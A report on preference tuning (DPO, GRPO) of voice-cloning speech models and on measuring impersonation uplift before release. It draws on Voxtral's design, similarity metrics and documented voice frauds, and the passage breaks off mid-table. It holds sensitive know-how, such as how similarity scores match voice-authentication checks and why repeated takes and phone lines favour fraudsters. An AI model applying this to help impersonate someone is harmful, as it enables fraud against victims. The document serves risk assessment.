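# Preference tuning of speech models and voice impersonation: measuring the added risk and deciding on release

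## Cloning a voice from a few seconds of speech

Text-to-speech software turns typed words into spoken audio. Older commercial systems spoke in a few fixed voices, each made from a professional actor's studio recordings. Many current systems can speak in anyone's voice, given a short recording of it. Researchers call this zero-shot voice cloning, where "zero-shot" means that the software needs no training on that person's voice. The term "voice cloning" probably entered the field through medicine. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, traces it to Yamagishi and collaborators, who in 2012 described synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, which often causes loss of speech.

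Developers now commonly finish training such a model with preference tuning, which makes it favour the outputs that people or automatic measures rank highest. They want speech that sounds more natural and more like the person copied, and so do impersonators. This raises the questions of how much the tuning helps an impersonator and who checks before the model is released to the public.

### One request through Voxtral TTS

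The French company Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026 and published its design in detail, so it can serve as the running example. A user supplies text and a reference clip, a short recording of the voice to be copied. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) gives the clip's length as 3 to 30 seconds.

The clip first goes through a neural codec, a network that compresses audio into tokens (entries from a fixed list) and can rebuild the sound from them. Voxtral's codec splits the clip into 80-millisecond frames and encodes each as 37 tokens. One is a "semantic" token with 8,192 possible values, which Liu and colleagues trained to match the internal states of a speech recogniser so that it represents the words. The other 36 are "acoustic" tokens with 21 possible levels each, and they encode the rest of the sound, including the voice's timbre. Three seconds of speech become about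 38 frames, or about 1,400 tokens, which amount to roughly 800 bytes.

Next comes a language model, which Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), the company's announcement, puts at 3.4 billion parameters. Its input is the clip's tokens followed by the text. It continues that sequence one frame at a time, predicting a semantic token for each new frame until it produces an end marker. For every frame a smaller network supplies the 36 acoustic values by a method called flow matching. It starts from random noise, x, and moves it towards plausible sound in eight steps:

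x(t + 1/8) = x(t) + v/8

Here v is the direction of change that the network computes at each step from the language model's internal state. The system rounds the result to the 21 levels, feeds the finished frame back into the language model and starts the next frame. The codec's decoder then turns the frames into audio.

The output keeps the voice of the clip because of how Liu and colleagues set up pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. Each example joined a voice recording, the transcript of a second recording, and the second recording itself, and only the prediction of the second recording counted towards the model's score. A model does well at this by carrying the voice over from the first recording to the second. The model can therefore already clone voices before any preference tuning begins.

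Some systems can replace the clip's tokens with a single vector representing who is speaking, which a network called a speaker encoder computes from the recording. Qwen3-TTS, from the Chinese company Alibaba, offers both options. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that the vector allows cloning in real time, while a clip with its transcript better preserves prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. King considers that one such vector contains too little information to reconstruct a person's identity, but enough to steer a model that can already produce a similar voice. Alibaba's later system, described in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), combines the two approaches by conditioning the flow-matching network on a speaker vector and on acoustic features of the clip. Its developers also trained the network on clips they had degraded with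 phone and laptop microphone effects, echo and lost data packets, so a clip no longer has to be clean to be usable.

A developer can also withhold the part of a model that processes the reference clip. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model, warns that the downloadable weights lack the codec's encoder, so supplying a reference clip fails. People who download the model get 20 preset voices, and Mistral's model card, also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, directs users who want another voice to the company's AI Studio.

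### How developers score a clone

Three automatic scores recur in nearly every paper on the subject. The one closest to impersonation is speaker similarity, or SIM. A speaker encoder produces one vector for the reference clip, a, and another for the generated speech, b, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between them:

SIM = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, (3, 4) for the clip and (4, 3) for the clone. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 24. Each vector has length 5, so SIM is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A stranger's voice at (4, −3) would score 0 against the same clip. Real encoders use much longer vectors, often of 192 numbers. SIM ranges from −1 to 1, and *Unseen Speaker and Language Adaptation for Lightweight Text-To-Speech with Adapters* (2025) describes a score of 1 as "same speaker".

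Word error rate (WER) measures intelligibility. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and WER is the number of words added, dropped or substituted in the transcript, as a percentage of the words in the original text. One wrong word in a sentence of twenty gives 5%. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes SIM as a measure of adherence to the clip and WER as a measure of adherence to the text. Modern recognisers handle odd pronunciation well, so King expects WER to make a system seem somewhat more intelligible than it is.

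Predicted naturalness is a model's estimate of how natural listeners would rate the speech on a scale from 1 to 5. UTMOS, a widely used predictor, was trained on the results of past listening tests. King says such predictions agree moderately with real listeners' ratings, and less well for kinds of synthetic speech missing from the predictors' training data.

Scores for genuine recordings give these numbers a scale. *WavTTS* (2026) lists them for Seed-TTS, a common benchmark in English and Chinese.

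| Score | Genuine English speech | Genuine Chinese speech |
|---|---|---|
| SIM | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Word error rate | 1.79% | 1.25% (by character) |
| Predicted naturalness (UTMOS) | 3.53 | 2.78 |

Two recordings of the same person therefore score well below 1, and clones can score higher. On the same benchmark, *CosyVoice 3* (2025) gives 0.734 for real English speech and 0.762 for clones by a model also named Seed-TTS. The clones probably score higher because the model copies the sound of the particular recording, including the room, which differs between two genuine recordings, rather than because they capture the person's voice better. The naturalness column is also odd, since real Chinese speakers are unlikely to be that much less natural than English ones. Liu and colleagues found that the successor metric, UTMOS-v2, was poorly calibrated across languages and only weakly related to listeners'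 preferences.

SIM scores from different encoders can't be compared directly. For example, Liu and colleagues computed Voxtral's score of 0.628 on the English benchmark with an encoder called ECAPA-TDNN, while the human score of 0.73 comes from an encoder based on WavLM, a general-purpose speech network. Differences between methods are also often small. *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) presents a rise from 0.664 to 0.685 as an improvement, but SIM can't be used to determine whether a difference of 0.02 would help an impersonator.

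### What SIM has in common with voice authentication

Speaker encoders come from speaker verification, the task of deciding automatically whether a recording comes from a claimed person. Some organisations use it to authenticate callers. The usual method, according to *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025), is to extract a vector from each of two recordings and compare the vectors by cosine distance. SIM is calculated the same way; a verification system adds a similarity threshold above which it accepts the caller. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) reports that the official SIM protocol of the Seed-TTS benchmark requires a version of WavLM fine-tuned for verification.

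So a developer who raises SIM is pushing the model's output toward what a voice-authentication system checks for. The effect on a given system is uncertain, because that system may use a different encoder and its own threshold, and may also run a detector for synthetic speech. Different encoders can give conflicting results. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how cloning systems represent queer and transgender voices, compared two groups of speakers under three encoders. For the cloning model ZONOS, one encoder showed significantly better similarity for the first group, another significantly worse, and the third no difference.

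SIM is less closely linked to how alike voices sound to people. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained speaker encoders under 35 conditions and compared their scores with 13 listeners' ratings of how alike pairs of voices sounded. Across 16,905 pairs of different speakers, they found almost no correlation (+0.07) between an encoder's accuracy at verification and how closely its ranking of the pairs matched the listeners' ranking. The training objective mattered much more. Changing it in one encoder raised agreement with listeners from 0.11 to 0.41 while the verification error stayed at 1.47%.

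The result from Chen and colleagues undercuts the assumption that a more accurate speaker verifier matches human judgments of voices more closely. It does not show that SIM is useless for judging clones, because they used natural recordings of different people and deliberately left out the easier task of telling same from different speakers. King's explanation for the gap is that verification networks learn to separate speakers from short samples, so they rely on cues from the anatomy of the vocal tract and miss accent and personal habits of rhythm, which a friend or relative might well notice. A gain in SIM is therefore better evidence about whether a clone will pass an automatic check than about whether it will convince a listener on the telephone.

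### Preference tuning and impersonation uplift

Preference tuning follows pretraining, which for Qwen3-TTS used more than five million hours of speech. The model just before tuning is the base checkpoint. The developer typically has it speak the same text several times, ranks or scores the results, and trains it towards the better ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores several outputs for one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. Both methods have been used to tune models on the same measures that are used to evaluate them. Liu and colleagues used DPO and chose the preferred and rejected outputs by WER, speaker similarity and UTMOS-v2, among other measures. Xiang and colleagues applied GRPO to their flow-matching network with a reward that combines verification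 similarity, intelligibility and predicted quality.

Better voice cloning has legitimate uses. A person who has lost the ability to speak may want a synthetic voice that is recognisably their own. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) counts this among the benefits of cloning, provided that the owners of voices can give, track and withdraw consent. Audiobooks need a voice that stays natural for hours. Dubbing needs one that stays recognisable in another language, and Mistral advertises Voxtral for speech translation because it can use a clip of a French speaker to produce English speech in the same voice and accent. None of these users would want a model that its developer had deliberately made worse at likeness. Unlike an impersonator, they have permission, and King points out that a commercial user with permission can generally obtain much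 more than three seconds of speech. The ability to work from a very short clip matters most to people who can't get longer recordings, including fraudsters but also patients whose only surviving recordings are old and brief.

Since the base checkpoint can already clone, the tuned model's performance alone says little about what the tuning did. Impersonation uplift is the increase in a model's ability to pass as a particular person that is due to a given training step. For preference tuning it is a subtraction:

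uplift = (share of tuned outputs that pass) − (share of base outputs that pass)

The base and tuned models must get the same clips and texts, and the same panel of listeners or verification system must judge the recordings from both. If listeners mistook 60 of 100 base recordings and 66 of 100 tuned ones for the real person, the uplift would be six percentage points. A tuned model could show no uplift and still be an excellent impersonator, because the base model had already learned to imitate voices in pretraining. Uplift is therefore relevant to deciding whether to tune a model, but deciding whether to release it also requires the tuned model's absolute success rate.

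The speech must also be generated with the same settings before and after tuning. Voxtral has a guidance setting that controls how strongly the acoustic network follows the language model's state, and Liu and colleagues found that raising it increased speaker similarity with no further training. If this setting differed, its effect would be mistaken for an effect of the tuning.

It can be hard to choose the base model for the comparison. Xiang and colleagues tuned their language model first, then trained the flow-matching network to cope with damaged clips, and then applied preference tuning to that network. Comparing the finished system with the checkpoint before all three steps would attribute the effects of the damaged-clip training to preference tuning. The problem is milder with Voxtral, whose DPO stage also included ordinary training on high-quality speech. A strict comparison would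 need a third model whose final stage included only that ordinary training.

The developer does the checking, mostly with scores it adopted to measure quality. Liu and colleagues compared Voxtral before and after DPO and report that speaker similarity changed by no more than 0.01. They also had listeners compare its clones with those of a competitor, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, for likeness and naturalness, and listeners preferred Voxtral's 68.4% of the time. The test doesn't measure what share of clones would pass for the real person, because a listener can prefer one clone to another without believing that either is real. *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible evaluation of text-to-speech, argues that the field's testing should extend to security and governance, partly because of telephone fraud. Mistral's model card makes the user responsible for obeying the law and avoiding misuse, and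 its licence section forbids any use that violates third parties' rights.

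## What documented voice frauds required of the clone

A fraudster's voice clone only has to be good enough for the particular lie. Impersonating a sobbing relative on a bad line requires a different quality of clone from impersonating a chief executive who has to answer questions. Real frauds give some idea of how good a clone must be, though in many of them nobody has established that the voice was synthetic.

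### The FBI's count for 2025

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the first to count complaints that mention AI, records 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all the complaints the centre received and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported losing. The table shows the types of crime in which a fake voice is most likely to play a part, with shares calculated from the FBI's totals. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments.

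| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all AI-related losses | Share of all losses to this crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 71% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 1.4% | 3.5% |
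| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Voice cloning is only one use of AI behind these numbers. In investment fraud, which accounts for most of the money, the FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once and to fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives, but its figures don't separate the conversations from the fake videos and voices.

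The FBI also reports losses of over $5 million from "distress" calls, in which the caller pretends that a relative is in trouble. The wording doesn't make clear whether this covers all such calls or only those where the victim suspected AI. If all of these losses, and all AI-related losses from business email compromise and government impersonation, had depended on a cloned voice, the total would be about $42 million, or 5% of the AI-related losses.

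The count could easily be too low, because victims who never doubted the voice had no reason to mention AI. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, respondents said that AI or a deepfake had featured in 12% of the scams their households suffered in 2025. That is over five times the share in the FBI's complaints, and Gallup warns that victims may fail to detect AI. Victims had reported only 13% of the scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, and 20% of those with losses of $2,000 or more. *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported amount. That range covers scams in general, and AI-related ones may go unreported at a different rate.

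The FBI argues that AI-related losses are undercounted. It compares the $632 million of AI-related investment losses with total investment fraud losses of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The gap is weak evidence for this, since it would be just as large if most investment fraudsters had used no AI.

The count may also be too high. A complaint qualifies if it contains AI-related information, and the victim doesn't have to prove anything. People who have read about voice cloning may suspect it when they have heard a good mimic. Some investment complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fictitious AI trading program. The FBI also counts the whole loss in each complaint, even if the fraudster used AI for only one message in a fraud that lasted months. Retellings tend to omit these qualifications. For example,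 iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI wrote only of a "reported AI-nexus".

### A kidnapping call in California

On 14 May 2026 a man telephoned Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, and said he was holding her daughter, who was in fact at work all day. *The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), her statement for a US Senate committee, describes five and a half hours of threats, during which she and her husband sent $5,400 to Mexico in several payments. She twice heard what sounded like her daughter's voice, first crying and apologising and then, about four hours later, speaking a single sad sentence.

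The evidence for a clone is that a mother recognised her child's voice, and Del Mastro never mentions AI in her statement. Parents know their children's voices well, but the mother heard only a few words, some of them through sobs, and a stranger had just told her whose voice it would be. An actress or an old recording might have convinced her.

Later accounts differ in how confidently they report that the voice was cloned. Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) calls the use of AI "suspected" and adds that police were still investigating. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, uses the word "reportedly". The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), an entry in a similar catalogue with an AI-generated summary, states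 the cloning as fact, as does the headline of Arshad (2026), *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. All four accounts rest on one woman's recollection, so they are not independent confirmations. A recording of the call or the fraudsters' own files could establish whether the voice was cloned.

### Executives who order payments

The sums are much larger when the target is a company. In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes. The worker had suspected phishing at first but, as Arshad recounts, put the doubt aside because the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues. Hong Kong police said at the time that they believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance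 from existing footage and added synthetic voices, with hardly any real interaction. This is better evidence of cloning than a victim's impression because it comes from investigators.

In the largest case, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment on 5 November 2026 charging three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, with defrauding companies around the world. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the sum as $129 million in its title and more than $100 million in its opening paragraph. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.) Police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the men between June and September. Extradition requests are pending, so all the details that follow are allegations.

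*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) describes how the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, often through their accounting departments. An employee first received an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The fraudsters then phoned or video-called the employee, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. Next they referred the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who gave payment instructions. Soall usually played the lawyer, working from a handwritten script.

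Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, writes that the men also used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. They may not have needed to, because an accounts clerk has probably never heard the voice of a partner at an international law firm, and any confident speaker with the right vocabulary would be enough. Neither Greig nor the Associated Press explains how investigators know the voices were synthetic.

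In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a transfer of $2.85 million in a fraud attempt that failed. The firm's operations staff, whom the fraudsters had not deceived, stopped the transfer at the last moment through an ordinary payment control. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes a written message from the supposed chief executive and a referral to a supposed lawyer, but no call in the executive's voice. The case therefore does not show that a voice clone fooled the employee.

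The case also gives a rough check on the FBI's count. The alleged $129 million is more than four times the $30.3 million that the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025. The two figures cover different periods and countries, since the alleged fraud ran from 2024 to 2026 and one UK technology company lost $11.5 million of the total. But five American victims on Greig's list (two hospitals, a bank, a finance company and a pet food company) lost about $20 million between them. If much of that fell in 2025, then either the FBI's total is missing large cases or the companies reported them without mentioning AI.

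### Two ministers and a president

In early February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked wealthy Italians for money to free journalists held in the Middle East. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which Italian police later traced to an account in the Netherlands and froze. The press attributed the minister's voice to AI, but the public evidence for that was largely that Moratti had found the call convincing, and a skilled mimic might also have convinced him.

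Four months later, someone opened an account in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio on Signal, a messaging service. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left AI-generated voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable that *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025. No financial loss is known. The State Department judged the voice to be synthetic, but the analysis behind that judgment is not public. The FBI had issued a public alert in May about messages impersonating senior US officials.

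The best-documented case is a political robocall in which listeners lost no money. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Recordings of the call exist, the political consultant Steve Kramer admitted commissioning it, and the magician who made the audio explained how he had used commercial cloning software. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

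### What each fraud needs of the voice

The next table lists the requirements that the cases suggest. The entries for likeness and naturalness are inferences, because nobody knows whether a worse clone would have succeeded with the same victims.

| Fraud | Likeness | Naturalness | Live response | Sound quality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family emergency call | Listener knows the voice intimately, but expects it to sound distorted by fear | Convincing crying or panic | Almost none, since an accomplice does the talking | Telephone | Seconds |
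| Executive ordering a payment | Depends on how well the employee knows the executive | Calm, businesslike speech | Usually needed; a prerecorded meeting can avoid it | Telephone or video call | Minutes |
| Official asking for money | Target knows the voice from broadcasts or slight acquaintance | Formal speech with some urgency | Needed | Telephone | Minutes |
| Official leaving a voicemail | As above | Ordinary speech | None | Messaging app | Seconds |
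| Political robocall | Recognisable to the public | Ordinary speech | None | Telephone | Under a minute |
| Celebrity endorsing an investment | Recognisable to the public | Polished speech | None | Social media video | Often minutes |

Live response matters most in deciding whether a text-to-speech model is relevant. Such a model speaks only the text it receives, so during a call somebody must type the replies or have a language model write them, and the victim may notice the delay. Fast systems such as Qwen3-TTS reduce that delay. A fraudster can also use voice conversion, which changes a live speaker's voice into someone else's, keeps the speaker's timing and emotion, and needs no text-to-speech model. Neither Greig nor the Associated Press identifies the method in the $129 million case, so the most expensive frauds on record may not have used the kind of model that an assessor of preference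 tuning is examining.

Recorded frauds are easier than live ones because the fraudster can generate the same sentence many times and keep the best version. This reduces what preference tuning adds. Suppose a base checkpoint produces a convincing take 30% of the time and the tuned model 40%. With one attempt, the uplift from tuning is ten percentage points. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one convincing take is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2%, for the base model and 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, for the tuned one, so the uplift is only about two points. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that handles a certain accent badly will tend to do so every time. The fraudster must also be able to tell which take is best. Still, an assessor who measures uplift on single outputs will probably overstate it for voicemails, robocalls and endorsement videos. The single-output figure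 is the right one for live calls, where the fraudster can't choose among several takes.

The amount of available speech also differs. Ministers and chief executives of large companies often have hours of interviews and speeches online, enough to train a model on their voice. Cloning from a short clip matters more for private people like Del Mastro's daughter, whose voice a stranger might find only in a short video. Arshad reports that scammers take samples from Instagram and TikTok, and cites a test by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of audio gave an "85% match" to the speaker. The article doesn't explain how McAfee calculated the match, so the figure can't be read as a SIM of 0.85.

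A traditional telephone line carries little sound above 3,400 hertz, so it removes some of the faults that reveal synthetic speech and some of the fine detail that makes a better model sound better. Part of any gain a developer measures on clean audio may therefore disappear on the phone. A panel of young volunteers with good headphones would also represent the victims poorly, since people aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints in the FBI's figures but suffered 39% of the losses.

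The usual scores are also a poor measure of the emotional speech used in the frauds. The Seed-TTS benchmark consists largely of read sentences, so a high SIM gives little indication of whether a model can imitate a particular woman having a panic attack. A developer who tuned a model for expressive speech could make it more useful for fake distress calls without changing its benchmark score.

Many impostors don't need to sound like a particular person. The roles that victims most often described to Gallup were a technical support worker (19%), a bank employee (15%), someone in government, politics or law enforcement (14%) and a financial adviser (13%). The victim has usually never heard the person before, so the voice only has to sound human and suit the role. The FBI describes a similar fraud in which job applicants disguise their voices in interviews to gain access to a company's network.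 More natural speech could help these impostors even if speaker similarity stayed the same. Impersonation uplift would miss that effect because it measures passing as a particular person, and a safeguard that only stops users from copying new voices wouldn't prevent it.

### How much of the work the voice does

Most of the pressure on Del Mastro came from a man who didn't need to sound like anyone she knew. He kept her on the line for hours, told her not to speak in the shops, threatened to sell her daughter, and demanded more money each time she paid. The daughter's voice lasted only a few seconds. Before Del Mastro heard it, he asked whether her daughter had panic attacks, which gave her a reason in advance for anything odd about the sound. A sceptic can reasonably argue from this case that such frauds succeed mainly through urgency and a few personal details, and that a slightly better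 clone would add almost nothing.

Older frauds support the sceptic. In 2017 the FBI described kidnapping hoaxes run from Mexican prisons, in which the callers dialled numbers without knowing who would answer. The victim heard a woman screaming for help, and some parents gave the callers their child's name. From 2015 a gang impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked rich people for money to free hostages. One member appeared on video calls in a silicone mask, the BBC reported in 2019. The gang took more than €50 million, far more than anyone is known to have paid Crosetto's impostors. Complaints that don't mention AI accounted for 99% of the business email compromise losses that the FBI recorded for 2025.

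People who hold the opposite view accept that the scams are old. Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told a Senate committee in July 2026 that AI was "industrializing" scams, not replacing them. He said a criminal can now make a convincing voice cheaply and with little technical skill (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A gang repeating the Le Drian fraud might need a laptop instead of a good mimic and a mask. Benda speaks for banks, which have an interest in attributing losses to new technology, but the New Hampshire call supports his point about skill, since a magician made it with a commercial product.

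Benda's reply is mainly about access, so it applies to any competent cloning model, tuned or not. A second reply concerns likeness, which tuning could affect. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people lower their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. The Arup case fits her claim, because the worker was suspicious until familiar faces and voices on a video call overcame the suspicion. But because the worker both saw and heard colleagues, the case doesn't show how much the voices contributed. The kidnapping hoaxes that relied on a stranger's scream don't refute her claim, because the FBI heard mostly from people who were fooled, and nobody knows how many parents hung up because the voice was wrong.

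The sceptics are probably right about distress calls like the one in the Del Mastro case, where a brief, tearful voice is easier to imitate convincingly and improving the likeness from good to very good would make little difference. Their argument is weaker when the target is an employee who knows the chief executive, has time to think and can ask a question. Complaint records can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the story. That takes an experiment in which listeners hear the same script in a stranger's voice, in the base model's clone and in the tuned model's clone.

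## How speech models are tuned for naturalness and speaker similarity

A base checkpoint given the same sentence and voice twice will produce two different recordings, because it selects among likely sounds partly at random. One recording may drop a word, and the other may sound more like the reference clip. Preference tuning makes high-scoring recordings more common, so its effect on impersonation depends heavily on what the scores measure. Technical reports usually disclose this, but often only in a formula or a list of settings.

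### Collecting and scoring candidates

*Magpie-TTS Preference Optimization*, NVIDIA's instructions for tuning its own speech model, describes the procedure. The developer pairs reference clips with texts that include ordinary sentences, tongue twisters and technical terms. The base checkpoint generates six recordings of each text. A speech recogniser measures each recording's character error rate, which is WER counted in letters, and a speaker encoder measures its SIM. A script then selects the best and worst recordings as the preferred and rejected outputs, so nobody has to listen to them. It discards the pair if the preferred recording has more than 1% of its characters wrong.

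Other developers choose their texts and clips differently. *Voxtral TTS* describes how Mistral's researchers had a language model write Voxtral's texts as replies to what the speaker says in the clip, or continuations of it, in the style of randomly chosen personas. The *AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model for generating and editing speech. The model's developers tuned its cloning on 10,000 combinations of text and clip. They sorted the clips into bands of 1–4, 4–8 and 8–15 seconds and added difficult texts full of repeated words. The shortest clips resemble what a fraudster might find of a private person's voice, so an assessor should note the clip lengths in a report as well as the rewards.

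Every candidate comes from the model itself, which limits what tuning can add. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* that preference optimization can make a model's existing patterns of delivery more or less likely but can't teach it patterns it never produces. A fraudster who can keep the best of several takes therefore gains less from tuning than one who must use the first. The limit is looser when the developer draws fresh candidates from the partly tuned model throughout training, as in GRPO, because each improvement becomes the starting point for the next.

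### DPO: learning from pairs

DPO needs only the pairs. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, a study of Korean speech synthesis, write out its loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. For one pair it is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ (log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)) − (log p₀(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁻)) ] )

- y⁺ is the preferred recording and y⁻ the rejected one, both made from the same text and reference clip.
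- p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to recording y, given that text and clip. It is the product of the probabilities of all the recording's tokens, so log p(y) is a sum over tokens.
- p₀(y) is the same probability according to a frozen copy of the base checkpoint.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses.

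When training begins, the two models are identical, so the square bracket is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the model in training then widens the gap between the two log-probabilities by 5, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. As the gap keeps growing, the loss levels off and the pair has less influence on training. The lower β is, the wider the gap has to become before this happens, so β controls how far the model can move from the base checkpoint.

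A low β can ruin a model. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tuned the open cloning model CosyVoice with β at 0.1 and again at 0.01. WER on the English Seed-TTS benchmark was 6.3% at 0.1 and 63.0% at 0.01. But NVIDIA's sample command also sets β to 0.01, so that value isn't harmful in itself. Its effect probably depends on the model, the data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

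The loss rewards only a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected recordings, and this gap can widen while the preferred recording becomes less probable. In the CosyVoice experiments, the preferred recordings were human speech and the rejected ones were the model's own. With β at 0.1, Vu and colleagues found that tuning lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.35 for a fixed set of human recordings and by 1.45 for the model's own. A model tuned to favour human recordings has therefore not necessarily become more likely to speak like them.

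Developers can also update the reference model, p₀, between rounds of tuning. Shin and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO, each using the previous round's model as p₀, so the final model could end up further from the original checkpoint than a single round would have allowed.

### The version for flow matching

Voxtral's language model assigns each semantic token a probability, so the formula above applies to it directly. The flow-matching network that produces the acoustic values computes only directions of change. Calculating the probability of a finished recording from these directions would take a lot of computation, so *Voxtral TTS* uses the network's prediction error in place of the probability.

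To measure that error, the training program takes the acoustic values of one frame, c, and mixes them with random noise, n:

x = (1 − t) × n + t × c

The number t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the recording remains. The true direction from the noise to the recording is u = c − n. The network receives x, t and the language model's internal state, and computes its own estimate of the direction, v. Its error for the frame is the squared distance ‖v − u‖², and adding up the frames gives e(y), the error for recording y. The frozen base network's error is e₀(y). A small error roughly means that the network is likely to generate something similar, so errors can replace log-probabilities if the sign is reversed:

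loss = −log σ( −β × [ (e(y⁺) − e(y⁻)) − (e₀(y⁺) − e₀(y⁻)) ] )

Suppose that tuning reduces the error on the preferred recording from 42 to 41 and increases the error on the rejected one from 50 to 51. The first round bracket is 41 − 51 = −10 and the second is 42 − 50 = −8, so their difference is −2. With β at 0.5, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. Both networks receive the same noise and t for each frame, so any difference between their errors comes from the tuning.

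Mistral's researchers set β to 0.1 for the semantic tokens and 0.5 for the acoustic values, then added the two losses. Training was sensitive to the acoustic loss. They stopped after one pass through the data because longer training on synthetic speech made the model sound more robotic.

Values of β in different reports are rarely comparable. *What Matters in Preference Post-Training of Continuous Autoregressive Speech Language Models* (Shen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same loss as Voxtral with β at 200, but it averages the error over all the acoustic values, while Voxtral sums it. Ten seconds of Voxtral speech contain 125 frames of 36 values each, or 4,500 values, so a β of 0.5 on the sum corresponds to 2,250 on the average.

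Shen and colleagues also tested which part of a model to tune. With 687 preference pairs, updating the last 16 layers of the language model more than halved the word errors and raised SIM somewhat. Updating only the flow-matching network changed little, even though that network produces the sound. The setting with the lowest training loss did not give the best speech, so a falling loss curve in a technical report is weak evidence that the cloned speech improved. All these comparisons rest on automatic scores, and the researchers had not yet run listening tests.

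### GRPO: scoring a whole group

GRPO uses every candidate. The current model produces a group of recordings for one text and clip, and each recording gets an advantage, a number that expresses how far its score lies above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

Here rᵢ is the score of candidate i, r̄ is the group's mean score, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of the tokens in candidates with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

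Cai and colleagues used GRPO in two stages to tune Audio8-TTS, a voice-cloning model with 0.6 billion parameters. In the first stage they scored each candidate for intelligibility and similarity:

r = 0.7 × (1 − WER/2) + 0.3 × (SIM/0.85)

WER enters as a fraction, so 5% is 0.05, and each bracket can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the model speaks a sentence of 20 words four times. (The example leaves out a penalty for overlong recordings.)

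| Candidate | Wrong words | SIM | Intelligibility | Similarity | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.912 | −0.28 |
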